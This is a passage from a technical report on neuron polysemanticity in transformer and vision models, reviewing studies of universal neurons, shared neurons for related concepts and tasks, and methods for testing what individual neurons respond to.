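Voita and colleagues suggest that these neurons are concentrated in the first half of the network because early layers handle simple patterns such as words, which are few enough for a large model to give many of them their own neurons. Later layers handle finer distinctions of meaning, which are too numerous for that. This is nearly the opposite of what Gurnee and colleagues concluded from Pythia, where early neurons appeared to respond to the most concepts.

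The two findings are compatible if early layers contain both kinds of neuron. Voita and colleagues mainly counted neurons that detect single tokens, while Gurnee and colleagues tested two-word phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Even if a small fraction of these are useful phrases, a model is much more likely to run out of neurons for phrases than for words. Model size may also matter, because token detectors became more common as OPT models grew, and the largest OPT model has almost ten times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study.

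A model's design can also affect how its neurons respond. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, and its neurons don't respond to small sets of tokens as neurons in the other models do. It is also the only one that normalises (rescales) the residual stream after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. Voita and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference.

### Neurons that recur when training is repeated

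Another way to find meaningful neurons is to compare copies of a model trained from different random starting weights. If a neuron in one copy has a close counterpart in all the others, it probably tracks something real in the text rather than being an accident of training. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied this idea to five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They expected neurons with counterparts to be monosemantic more often.

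They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For neuron $i$ in the first model, they looked for the most similar neuron in each of the other four, and computed

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho^{\,m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$. The second term, $\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$, is the correlation between neuron $i$ and a random mixture of neurons from one layer of model $m$. Subtracting it removes the similarity that any direction in the layer would show. If a neuron's correlation averages 0.9 with its best match and 0.3 with the best random mixture, its excess correlation is 0.6.

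In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons count as universal with a cut-off of 0.5. That is about 1.3%, roughly the same share as in a small Pythia model, while the share in GPT-2 small was 4.2%. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled cut-off, and a different one would change these percentages.

Most of the universal neurons have clear interpretations. The most common kind fires on one word or part of a word and appears mainly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron fires most strongly on the letter by itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Neurons that respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma, are most common in layers 4 to 6. Others respond to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers raise or lower the probability of a group of next tokens, such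 as years between 1700 and 2050.

The share of neurons that are universal, 1% to 5%, does not measure how many are monosemantic. A neuron with one clear meaning may have no counterpart if another training run splits that meaning between two neurons. A polysemantic neuron could also recur in every run if the training data makes it useful to put the same two concepts on one neuron. The models were also small and trained on the same data, so the study doesn't show which neurons would recur in a different kind of model.

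The universal neurons also complicate the earlier argument from weights. They tend to have large weights and strongly negative input biases compared with other neurons in their layers, so they activate rarely but strongly. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues say they would expect this pattern from monosemantic neurons, but in the Pythia study, large input weights and negative biases were evidence of superposition. Both interpretations are reasonable, because the weights indicate that a neuron is selective, but not how many concepts it responds to. A neuron for one rare word and a neuron for fifty rare phrases must both be inactive on most text.

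### Counts from newer models

The models discussed so far date from 2019 to 2023, apart from the networks that researchers trained for their own experiments. Results from newer models are more mixed, and still don't give an overall percentage of neurons that respond to several concepts.

Unlike most of the other studies, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* sampled neurons at random, taking 20 from each of three layers in GPT-2 XL and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In all three Llama layers, a neuron's descriptions were often almost as varied as random descriptions, but, as the previous section explained, they were too inaccurate to show that the neurons are polysemantic. In a small check, one of the paper's authors labelled the passages for six neurons without seeing the model's descriptions, and the author's ratings of polysemanticity agreed closely with the automatic scores. This supports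 the method's scoring of similarity but does not test its selection of passages.

Arora and colleagues give a more favourable view of the same model. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced which neurons contributed most to the answer. An automatic method picked out 257, and the researchers chose 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions, such as Texas locations or statehood. Other descriptions fit the task less well. One neuron that helps produce "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. Because the researchers selected the 23 neurons for their descriptions, these examples show that a modern model has usable single neurons, but not whether such neurons are typical.

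*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) counted neurons that are critical for processing particular languages. Neurons shared between languages and neurons exclusive to one language each made up roughly 0.3% of all the neurons in a model, a total that may include units outside the MLP layers. Newer models with stronger multilingual abilities tended to have a higher proportion of shared neurons.

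A neuron shared between languages is not necessarily polysemantic. For example, a neuron that fires on "dog", "chien" and "Hund" responds to three words for one concept. If better models represent meaning more independently of language, their neurons could be shared more between languages without being more polysemantic.

Shared spelling can also make a neuron seem to respond to several concepts when it only tracks a word. For example, a neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers may seem to combine finance with geography. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measured how well MLP neurons separate different senses of the same word. In the 12-layer GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA models, fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer passed its test. The highest figure was 1.8%, in the first layer of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Probes on the neurons that passed could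 identify the sense with more than 90% accuracy, while probes on the other neurons did little better than chance.

The test was strict because it required a score of 2 on a scale where 0.8 is conventionally considered a large difference. Lowering the requirement to 1.5 roughly doubled the number of neurons that passed. The remaining 99% of neurons do not necessarily track spelling, since many may not respond to the tested words at all. Still, the result means that a researcher who finds a neuron firing on two unrelated topics should check whether the two sets of passages share a word.

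The most optimistic recent figures come from a model designed to have neurons that are easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The score below measures how accurately a language model can use a description of a neuron to tell which texts activate it. The score is an average over 100 neurons, and guessing would give 0.5.

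| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Dense, minimal width | 0.565 |
| Dense, same prediction error as the sparse model | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 0.866 |

Adding neurons helped somewhat, but forcing most of them to be inactive helped much more. The researchers inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons from the sparse model, and all 20 had a specific meaning, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. The sample is small, though. If about 14% of the model's neurons had no specific meaning, a random sample of 20 would still include none of them one time in twenty. The result is still striking because Bricken and colleagues had tried to produce monosemantic neurons by making activations sparse and concluded in 2023 that this approach could not fully succeed.

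### How depth and size change the answer

Polysemanticity shows no consistent trend with depth. The early layers have the clearest polysemantic neurons in Pythia but the clearest single-word neurons in OPT. The PRISM scores neither rise nor fall consistently across early, middle and late layers, although 20 neurons per layer is too few to detect a modest trend. Gupta and Kumar found that the median unit in a late layer of an image classifier was more polysemantic than three-quarters of the units in the layer before it. The classifier is not a transformer, however, and their index has the problems described in the previous section.

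What neurons respond to changes predictably with depth. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to words and short phrases, and those in middle layers to contexts such as French text or Go code. Neurons in late layers are easier to understand by the next tokens they promote or suppress. A study that tests only words will therefore find its clearest neurons in early layers, while one that tests topics will find them in middle layers. This difference in what researchers tested probably explains some of the disagreement about depth.

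The effect of model size also depends on the measure. Larger OPT models have more single-word neurons, and larger Pythia models have better single neurons for programming languages and facts. But GPT-2 medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, and OpenAI's neuron explanations were worse for larger models. Larger models may have dedicated neurons for more concepts while also learning many finer concepts that are harder to name and less likely to recur in the same form, which would fit all of these results. Nobody has tested this directly by applying one measure to random samples of neurons across a wide range of model sizes.

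### Why "hard to explain" does not mean "polysemantic"

Several kinds of neuron can have a single function even though the passages that activate them share no topic. Voita and colleagues found neurons that respond to a token's position regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten of these neurons respond to different positions and together cover the whole input. The passages that activate such a neuron could be about anything, so someone who reads them for meaning would find unrelated topics.

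Other neurons have a clear effect, but it is unclear what activates them. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that has almost no influence on which next token ranks highest. When they fixed its activation at a high value, the model spread its probability over more tokens, as if it were less certain. They suspect the neuron adjusts the model's confidence, though raising the activation sometimes had the reverse effect. If they are right, the neuron should fire when the next word is hard to guess, which can happen in passages on unrelated subjects.

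A reader may also lack the concept that a neuron responds to. Someone who had never heard of prime numbers might describe a neuron that fires on 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 as responding to assorted small numbers. Language models learn from far more specialised text than any one person has read, so some of their neurons may respond to distinctions that an annotator, or an explainer model asked for one short phrase, would not recognise.

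Finally, many neurons may not have separate responses to count. In GPT-2, the inputs to a typical non-universal neuron's nonlinearity roughly follow a bell curve. The neuron's response varies by degrees over almost all text, rather than switching on for only a few concepts. The number of topics it responds to therefore depends on the cut-off for counting a response, and might be two at one cut-off and twenty at a lower one. The neuron may contribute to many features at once, as superposition would predict, but reading the passages that activate it most won't reveal how many.

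To show that a neuron is polysemantic, a researcher has to find at least two unrelated concepts that each activate it on their own. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that respond to two-word phrases. No study has yet done it for a random sample of neurons in a large modern model.

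## Do related concepts such as cat and dog share neurons while unrelated ones do not?

If only concepts that people consider related shared neurons, "cat" would share neurons with "dog" but not with "tax law". An engineer who switched off the neurons for "cat" would then know roughly which other concepts to check for damage.

This idea combines two claims. The sharing claim is that related concepts have more neurons in common than chance would produce, and the separation claim is that unrelated concepts do not. The sharing claim could be true and the separation claim false, for example if every concept used the same hundred general-purpose neurons and related concepts also shared some more specific ones.

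The claim that unrelated concepts use separate neurons has to allow for some overlap by chance, because a layer has too few neurons to keep all unrelated concepts apart. If each concept uses 154 of a layer's 3,072 neurons, at most 19 concepts can have entirely separate sets. With 1,000 concepts, each neuron is used by an average of 50. Finding one neuron that fires on both dice and poetry therefore doesn't refute the claim, and doing so would require comparing many pairs of concepts.

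### A test with cat, dog and car

The studies with usable figures compared things other than cats and dogs, such as pieces of furniture, facts about companies and types of reasoning. The following example uses cats and dogs, with invented numbers, to show how to test the two claims.

One way to test this is to put the nouns cat, dog, horse, car and tax into the same few hundred sentences, such as "They argued about the ___ all evening", and record one layer's activations at the noun. The sentences have to match because ordinary texts about cats and dogs often come from the same places, such as pet forums, while texts about cars come from elsewhere. Otherwise, a neuron that responds to the style of forum posts could look like a neuron for pets. Each sentence should also contain only one of the five nouns, because the words "cat" and "dog" often appear together, and a "dog" sentence that mentions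 a cat could activate a neuron that responds only to cats.

The next step is to rank the neurons for each noun by how much more active they are on it than on a few hundred other nouns in the same sentences, and to keep the top 5%, which is 154 neurons. Two random sets of this size share about eight neurons, as calculated earlier. Suppose that the fairer baseline, reshuffled sets, gives 14. Repeating the measurement for "cat" with new sentences then shows how much two sets for the same concept overlap.

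| Pair | Neurons shared, out of 154 |
|---|---|
| Cat and cat, with new sentences | 130 |
| Cat and dog | 60 |
| Cat and horse | 45 |
| Cat and car | 25 |
| Cat and tax | 14 |
| Reshuffled sets | 14 |

With these results, the claim that related concepts share neurons would hold for cat and dog. The claim that unrelated concepts do not share neurons would hold for tax but not for car. People own and look after both cats and cars, and the two words begin with the same letters, so they are not completely unrelated. A researcher who tested only one "unrelated" noun could get either answer, depending on the noun.

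Some of the overlap might also come from the layer's input. A language model starts with one vector for each token, and related words already have similar vectors. According to *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), "cat" is among the nearest neighbours of "dog" in GPT-2, with a similarity of 0.38 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Each neuron takes a dot product with its input, so similar inputs tend to produce similar activations. If 3,072 neurons had random input weights and received these two vectors directly, the top-5% sets for "cat" and "dog" would share about 28 neurons instead of the eight expected by chance, even though the layer had learned nothing about animals. A useful comparison would therefore be the same test with random input weights.

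### Evidence that related concepts share neurons

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) report the largest overlaps, in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*. They collected sentences for 1,641 concepts, most of which are single senses of English words, such as "chair" as a seat or "chair" as a professorship. For each concept, they scored every unit in a model by how well its highest activation in a sentence predicted whether the concept was present. They call the best units for a concept its experts. To compare two concepts, they took the top 1% of units for each and divided the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one.

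Their units come from the linear layers in both the attention and MLP parts of each block, so not all of them are neurons as this report defines the term. Only four in nine belong to the wide hidden layer of an MLP. The table shows some of the closest concepts in RoBERTa-large, an encoder similar to BERT.

| Concept | Concepts with high overlap |
|---|---|
| Chair (seat) | table 0.46, bed 0.36, cup 0.34, floor 0.33 |
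| Chair (professorship) | fellow 0.37, director 0.30, administration 0.24, member 0.24 |
| Phone (device) | subscriber 0.42, talk 0.34, user 0.32, message 0.32 |
| Suspension (mixture) | solution 0.49, deposit 0.44, material 0.43, powder 0.42 |

Two random top-1% sets would have an overlap of about 0.005. RoBERTa-large has 221,184 units, so each set contains about 2,212. "Chair" and "table" share roughly 1,390 of them, compared with 22 expected by chance. Picking the closest of 1,640 other concepts favours high values, but with random sets even the highest would almost certainly be below 50 shared units. The location of the units doesn't explain the result either, because two sets drawn from the same tenth of the model would still share only about 221 units by chance.

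The overlap follows meaning more than spelling. The two senses of "chair", a professorship and a piece of furniture, must have an overlap of 0.24 or less, because neither is among the other's five closest concepts. The professorship sense therefore shares more units with "director" than with the furniture sense.

However, the table also suggests that overlap depends on how often words appear together, not just on how similar their meanings are. A phone isn't much like a subscriber, and a chair isn't much like a cup, but these words often appear in the same texts. Suau and colleagues did not remove sentences that mention both concepts, so we can't tell how much of the overlap between "chair" and "table" comes from such sentences.

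The sets also consist mostly of weak detectors. The typical word sense had 2,212 units in its set, but only seven units scored at least 0.95. The overlap therefore shows that chairs and tables affect many of the same units, but not that the best detectors of chairs also detect tables. The published examples cover only the closest concepts, so they support the claim that related concepts share units but do not test whether unrelated concepts have separate ones.

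The results are similar for facts. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a type of fact, or relation, such as who runs a company or who someone's mother is, regardless of the company or person. They gave Llama-2 models prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" and scored each neuron by how well its average activation distinguished one of 12 relations from the others. They kept the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons for each relation.

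The smaller model, with seven billion parameters, has 835,584 such units. This counts the outputs of all three matrices in each MLP layer separately, so one gated neuron counts as two units, and the layer's output coordinates are also included. Two random sets of 3,000 units would share about 11. The sets for "mother" and "father" share 2,053, but the prompts for these relations named many of the same celebrities, which could account for much of the overlap. A better example is the pair of sets for a person's occupation and an athlete's playing position, because the prompts for these relations had almost no people in common. These sets share 297 units, about 28 times as many as expected by chance.

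Liu and colleagues also found units for 11 concepts, such as "company", "city" and "landmark". They used prompts such as "Lincoln has a", in which the answer depends on the person or thing rather than on a particular relation. In the larger, 13-billion-parameter model, the units for "company" overlapped substantially with those for company CEOs, and the units for "landmark" with those for a landmark's continent. But the units for "person" overlapped little with those for relations such as a person's mother, even though these are clearly related. The researchers suggest that "person" may be too general. Most of the units belonged only to a concept or only to a relation.

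In the larger of the two models, several relations involving location, including a landmark's country, a company's headquarters and a star's constellation, shared many units. In the smaller model they did not, although both models had the same training data. Knowing that two concepts are related is therefore not enough to predict how much they will overlap in a particular model.

This study also shows how easy it is to find a relationship after the fact. When the researchers set the units for constellations to zero, both models became worse at naming a landmark's continent. The researchers call these relations only loosely related, but suggest that both involve location. They explain the overlap between a company's CEO and a person's father by noting that both answers are people. These explanations may be right, but 12 relations make 66 pairs, and it would be hard to find one without a link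 of this kind. A fair test of the separation claim has to choose the unrelated pairs before measuring the overlap.

### Similar images and influential neurons

Suau's and Liu's teams selected units that predict a concept, whether or not the model uses them to produce its answer. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead selected neurons that influence the answer, using transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They count each output of the first matrix in an MLP layer as a neuron.

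For each photograph, the method builds a path of one neuron from every layer. Starting in the first layer, it adds the neuron from each layer that gives the path the highest influence score. To calculate the score, it raises the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual activations in 20 steps, and measures at each step how strongly they affect the probability of the correct class. Setting the neurons on the final paths to zero lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 26.5 percentage points, depending on the model. A neuron can be very active without having much influence. Zeroing the most active neuron in each layer changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in three of the four models, and lowered it by 2.8 points in the other.

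The researchers then counted how often each neuron appeared on the paths for the 50 photographs in a class and compared the counts between classes. For randomly chosen examples, the classes with the most similar counts tended to show similar things, and those with the least similar counts very different things. This evidence comes closest to testing whether related concepts such as cat and dog share neurons that influence the output.

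The strength of the effect is unclear because Wang and colleagues give examples rather than an overall correlation or a chance level. If each path in a 12-layer model used random neurons, two classes would have a similarity of only about 0.016, where 1 means they use identical neurons. But a few neurons that appear on the paths for most photographs would raise the similarity of every pair, including a cat and a lorry. The ranking of classes therefore supports the idea that related classes share more neurons, but we can't tell from it whether the most dissimilar classes share more than chance would predict.

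In photographs, animals that people group together usually look alike and often appear against similar backgrounds, so neurons that respond to fur or grass could produce the same ranking as neurons that respond to a broader idea of animals. Comparing a photograph of a cat with a cartoon of a dog would help distinguish these explanations.

### Unrelated tasks also share neurons

The best evidence on whether unrelated concepts use separate neurons concerns tasks rather than concepts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 tasks in six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. The tasks fall into four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers chose these domains because different brain networks support them in people, although many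 of the individual tasks have not been tested with brain scans.

Each item has two versions with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". For each MLP neuron $i$, the researchers calculated

$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

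Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. The product estimates how much $m$ would change if the neuron had its activation from the other version. A neuron that responds to plural nouns has a large difference in activation between the two versions, but it gets a high score only if its activation also affects the choice between "are" and "is".

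The researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons for each task. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one, as Suau's team did. They repeated this with different cut-offs. The last column shows the overlap that two random sets of the same size would have.

| Neurons kept | Same domain | Different domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
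| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Tasks in the same domain overlap more than tasks in different domains at every cut-off, as expected if related concepts share neurons. But tasks in different domains also overlap far more than random sets would. At the top 0.1% cut-off, a typical set has about 2,000 neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 116 of them, compared with two expected by chance.

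The high-scoring neurons are mostly in the same middle-to-late layers, so their sets would overlap more by chance than sets drawn at random from the whole model. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if all the top-0.1% sets came from the same tenth of the model, the chance overlap would be only about 0.5%, a sixth of the actual figure.

Every task might instead depend on a common core of neurons, for example to format the answer correctly. A core of about 115 neurons would account for the average overlap between domains, even if the domains shared no other neurons. However, language tasks overlap with tasks in other domains by only 1.0%, or about 40 neurons, so a core common to all four domains can't be much larger than that. Physical reasoning tasks overlap with other domains by 4.7%, or about 180 neurons, so the reasoning domains must share some neurons that language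 tasks don't use. Reshuffling the sets, as in the cat-and-dog example, would show how much overlap remains after accounting for neurons that appear in many sets, but Han and colleagues don't report this baseline.

The neurons that different domains share seem to have little effect on the model's answers. The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and changed their activations while the model performed another. They replaced each activation with its value from the other version of the same problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. Changing the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on tasks in other domains by less than half a point.

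The contrast was weaker for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The contrast also shrank when the researchers changed more neurons. In one 32-billion-parameter model, changing the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in other domains. The separation between domains is therefore a matter of degree, strongest for the few most important neurons and weaker when less important ones are included.

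### Similar topics or similar reasoning?

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words. Physical reasoning questions, for example, mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings. To check whether this explains the result, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups, first by shared neurons and then by how similar their prompts were. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. The best measure of prompt similarity, which uses a separate model to compare the meaning of sentences, scored 0.39. Similarity between the model's own input vectors scored 0.04.

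So neuron overlap reflects the type of reasoning better than the similarity of the prompts, but the meaning of the prompts still seems to matter. When the researchers controlled for sentence similarity, tasks in the same domain had an overlap 0.14 standard deviations higher than tasks in different domains. When they controlled for cruder measures of similarity instead, such as counts of shared words, the difference was 0.38 to 0.47. This suggests that better measures of meaning explain more of the grouping, so an even better one might leave less for the type of reasoning to explain.

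The tasks in a domain can also have similar answers. The answer is a number in most arithmetic tasks and an emotion in several social ones. Since the method measures each neuron's effect on the answer, it could pick out neurons that promote numbers or emotion words rather than neurons involved in arithmetic or social reasoning. Comparing prompts would not reveal this problem.

The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which does well on the language tasks but fails most of the others. The analysis mainly separated language from everything else, and the three reasoning domains were much less distinct than in the large models. They argue that GPT-2 represents the meanings of the words in these tasks, so similar meanings alone can't produce the groups. The argument is reasonable, but GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, which makes the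 comparison less reliable. The method identifies neurons that change the answer, so there may have been few to find.

These results suggest that how many neurons cat and dog share depends on what the model is using the words for. For example, a model could be asked whether a cat would float, whether a dog would float, and whether a cat wants to be left alone. The two cat questions should share more neurons if neurons respond to topics, while the two floating questions should share more if neurons respond to types of reasoning. Putting every noun into the same sentences, as in the earlier example, would measure only the effect of topic, because the type of reasoning stays constant. A fuller test would vary both the animal and the question.

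### Where in the model does sharing follow similarity?

A single figure for a whole model can hide large differences between layers. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026), Pan, Wu and colleagues compared 14 subjects, including mathematics, physics, law and history, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded MLP neuron activations at the last token of each prompt. For each subject, they ranked the neurons in each layer by average activation and kept the top 500. The model has 11,008 neurons per layer, so two random sets of 500 would share about 23.

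The pattern changed with depth:

- At layer 5 of 36, nearly all pairs of subjects had a high overlap, whether or not they were similar.
- At layer 15, similar subjects shared more neurons than dissimilar ones.
- At layer 25, this difference was clearest, although dissimilar subjects still had a substantial overlap.
- At layer 35, the overlap rose again across subjects, and the groups became less distinct.

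Average activation strength within a layer differed little between subjects, so the subjects differed mainly in which neurons were active.

The method probably exaggerates the overlap between dissimilar subjects. Pan and colleagues ranked neurons by average activation alone, so neurons active on almost any text enter every set. Where they measured activation could also matter. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same words, so early neurons that respond to individual words would be active in every subject. Neurons near the end of the model help choose an answer letter, whatever the subject. This would explain why the subjects were most distinct in the middle layers, but they did not test this. Measuring at the words that identify the subject, such as "enzyme" or "plaintiff", might reveal more separation in the early layers.

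Among the other language-model studies, Liu and colleagues also found most of their relation units in the middle layers. Han and colleagues found the neurons for all four domains mostly in the middle-to-late layers, though those for language tasks also appeared early on. Suau and colleagues combined all layers when they measured overlap, so we can't tell from their furniture example which layers contain the shared neurons. The early Pythia neurons that respond to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" show that unrelated phrases can share neurons in early layers, but not whether they do so more often than chance.

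There is good evidence that related concepts share neurons, especially in the middle layers, where related subjects, facts and tasks overlap more than less related ones. In the early layers, the school-subject results show no sign that more similar subjects share more neurons, though the choice of token may be responsible. Unrelated concepts also share neurons when measured against the simplest chance baseline, since even tasks in different domains share many times more neurons than random sets would. Unrelated concepts could still use separate neurons outside a general-purpose core, but testing that would require comparing pairs chosen in advance with reshuffled sets.

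## Does a shared neuron hold separate concepts or one thing they have in common?

Counting shared neurons can show that "cat" and "dog" overlap, but not what a shared neuron responds to. It might respond to cats and dogs as two separate concepts, to pets in general, or to fur. An engineer needs to know which before switching the neuron off, because switching off a neuron for pets could affect text about goldfish, while switching off a neuron for fur could affect text about winter coats.

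### Four explanations for one neuron

The simplest explanation is that the neuron responds to separate concepts, as unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 appears to do with cats and cars.

A neuron that responds to one broad category can also look as if it responds to several concepts. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports a small human check that included one such neuron. The language model's descriptions of it almost all mentioned units of time, and the human annotator labelled the same clusters of passages as time measurements. Someone who listed times of day, durations and dates separately would have counted three concepts.

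The concepts may instead have a part or shape in common. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied the units that feed the final layer of several image classifiers. They blurred one region of a photograph and checked whether a unit's activation fell below a threshold, which would show that the unit depends on that region. One unit in ResNet-50, which is not a transformer, depends on the beak in photographs of jays, vultures and kites. Another depends on the ears of foxes and the tops of churches.

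Fox ears and church tops are both triangular, and Geng and colleagues suggest that this may be why one unit responds to both. Blurring can't confirm that, because it removes shape, texture and fine detail at once. A better test would be to show the classifier tents, pine trees and warning signs, which are triangular but unrelated to foxes or churches.

Finally, the neuron may respond to a word, as in the earlier example of a neuron that fires on both meanings of "bank".

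Each explanation predicts something different about inputs that nobody has tried yet:

| Explanation | Example | What else should activate the neuron? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts | Cat faces and fronts of cars | Nothing that merely resembles both |
| Broader category | Times of day and durations | Other units of time, such as fortnights |
| Shared part or shape | Fox ears and church tops | Tents and pine trees, but not domed churches |
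| Shared word | Loans from a bank and the bank of a river | A bank of switches, but not "lender" |

Counting the concepts a unit is involved in can't show whether it responds to each one separately or to something they share. Geng and colleagues also studied Swin, a vision transformer, and looked for the few final-layer units that were enough to reproduce each prediction. For 327 of the 1,000 classes, one particular unit was among them in at least 1% of the class's images. That unit could respond to many unrelated things, or to one property that is common in photographs, such as a type of background.

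### Can a broad enough theme explain any neuron?

Some people who have explored GPT-2 XL's neurons argue that "polysemantic" is a misnomer. In their view, most of these neurons have a single abstract theme that can appear in text in many ways, and combinations of such themes make up the concepts that people have words for. Whether a neuron seems to respond to one concept or several may also depend on the observer's language. English uses "gate" for both a garden entrance and a car park barrier. To a speaker of a language with a separate word for each, a neuron for gates would seem to respond to two concepts.

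The argument has some merit because the usual definition of polysemanticity depends on human judgement. Barez and colleagues describe polysemantic neurons as responding to concepts that seem unrelated "from a human perspective", but they accept that a network can have coherent concepts for which people have no description. A neuron could therefore be polysemantic by this definition and still respond to only one concept.

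The observer may lack the right concept, as in the earlier example of prime numbers. A comment on the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same point with a unit that tracks entropy, which rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix.

In a similar case, a group of units in InceptionV1 initially confused Olah and colleagues. Photographs that activate these units could show almost any object, but the units respond to fine detail on one side of an image region and smooth areas on the other. This contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, so the units probably help the network find boundaries.

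A theme that is vague enough can unite any two concepts. Dice and poetry both involve counting (spots on dice, syllables in verse), both are ancient, and people enjoy both in company. Someone can always find such a link after seeing what activates a neuron, so the link by itself is not evidence that the neuron responds to it. The theme also has to predict what else will activate the neuron.

Suppose a neuron fires on 90 of 100 recipes and 85 of 100 erotic stories, and somebody proposes that its theme is sensual pleasure. If that is right, the neuron should also fire on descriptions of perfume, massages and warm baths. If it fires on 70 of 100 such passages, the theme is a good description. If it fires on only three, about as often as on random passages (two of 100), the theme is a poor description and the neuron probably responds to two concepts. The researcher should also check for shared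 words, since recipes and erotic stories might both mention cream.

Using *NeuronScope*, a method that splits each neuron's description into separate meanings, Liu and colleagues list three meanings for one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B: distinctive parts of domain names, brand names made by joining words, and names in program code that run words together. An older method, which writes one description per neuron, gave examples such as "homedepot" and "americanstandard". All of these could be examples of one concept, words written without a space between them. If so, the neuron should also fire on hashtags and on typing errors such as "thankyou". A fair comparison would score this single description against the three narrower ones on the same new text.

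### How researchers tested the cat-and-car neuron

The evidence that unit 4e:55 responds to separate concepts comes partly from images that researchers generated to activate it. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the method. It starts with random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and adjusts the pixels slightly to raise it. It repeats both steps many times. Unlike a collection of photographs, the resulting image contains little that is there only by coincidence, because the method made every change to raise the activation.

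A single image may show only one of the things that activate a unit, so the method can generate several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image $a$, it computes a matrix $G_a$ from the activations in one layer:

$$G_{a,ij} = \sum_{x,y} h_i(x,y)\,h_j(x,y), \qquad C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \cos(G_a, G_b)$$

Here $h_i(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$ in the image, where a channel is one detector applied at every position. An entry of $G_a$ is large if two channels are active in the same places, so the matrix summarises the image's textures regardless of where they appear. $C$ is higher when the matrices are less alike, and the method maximises it together with the unit's activation.

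The generated images sometimes support a single explanation. For one unit, they all showed balls, though the balls looked quite different. For another, the first image looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly responds to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, which "fur texture" predicted but "dog" would not have.

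The varied images generated for unit 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues saw cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in them, and concluded that no subtle property united these features. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, explains the reasoning using sleekness. If the unit responded to sleek things, the generated images should also include snakes and ferrets, but they do not.

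The result is good evidence against obvious themes such as sleekness, but it isn't conclusive. A small set of generated images shows what activates the unit most strongly, so it could miss snakes if they activated the unit only moderately. The reward for variety can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes. Recording the unit's response to many photographs of snakes, ferrets and other sleek things would be a more direct test.

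The unit's response to foxes suggests that two of the explanations apply at once. The unit seems to respond to a small category, the faces of certain furry animals, and separately to cars. It therefore seems to combine two concepts, rather than three (cats, foxes and cars) or a single theme that covers them all.

### Describing neurons with AND, OR and NOT

Another approach describes a unit with a logical formula. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier that recognises scenes. They used pictures whose pixels annotators had labelled with 1,105 concepts, such as "water" and "river". For each unit, they marked the pixels where its activation was in the top 0.5% and looked for the formula that best matched them.

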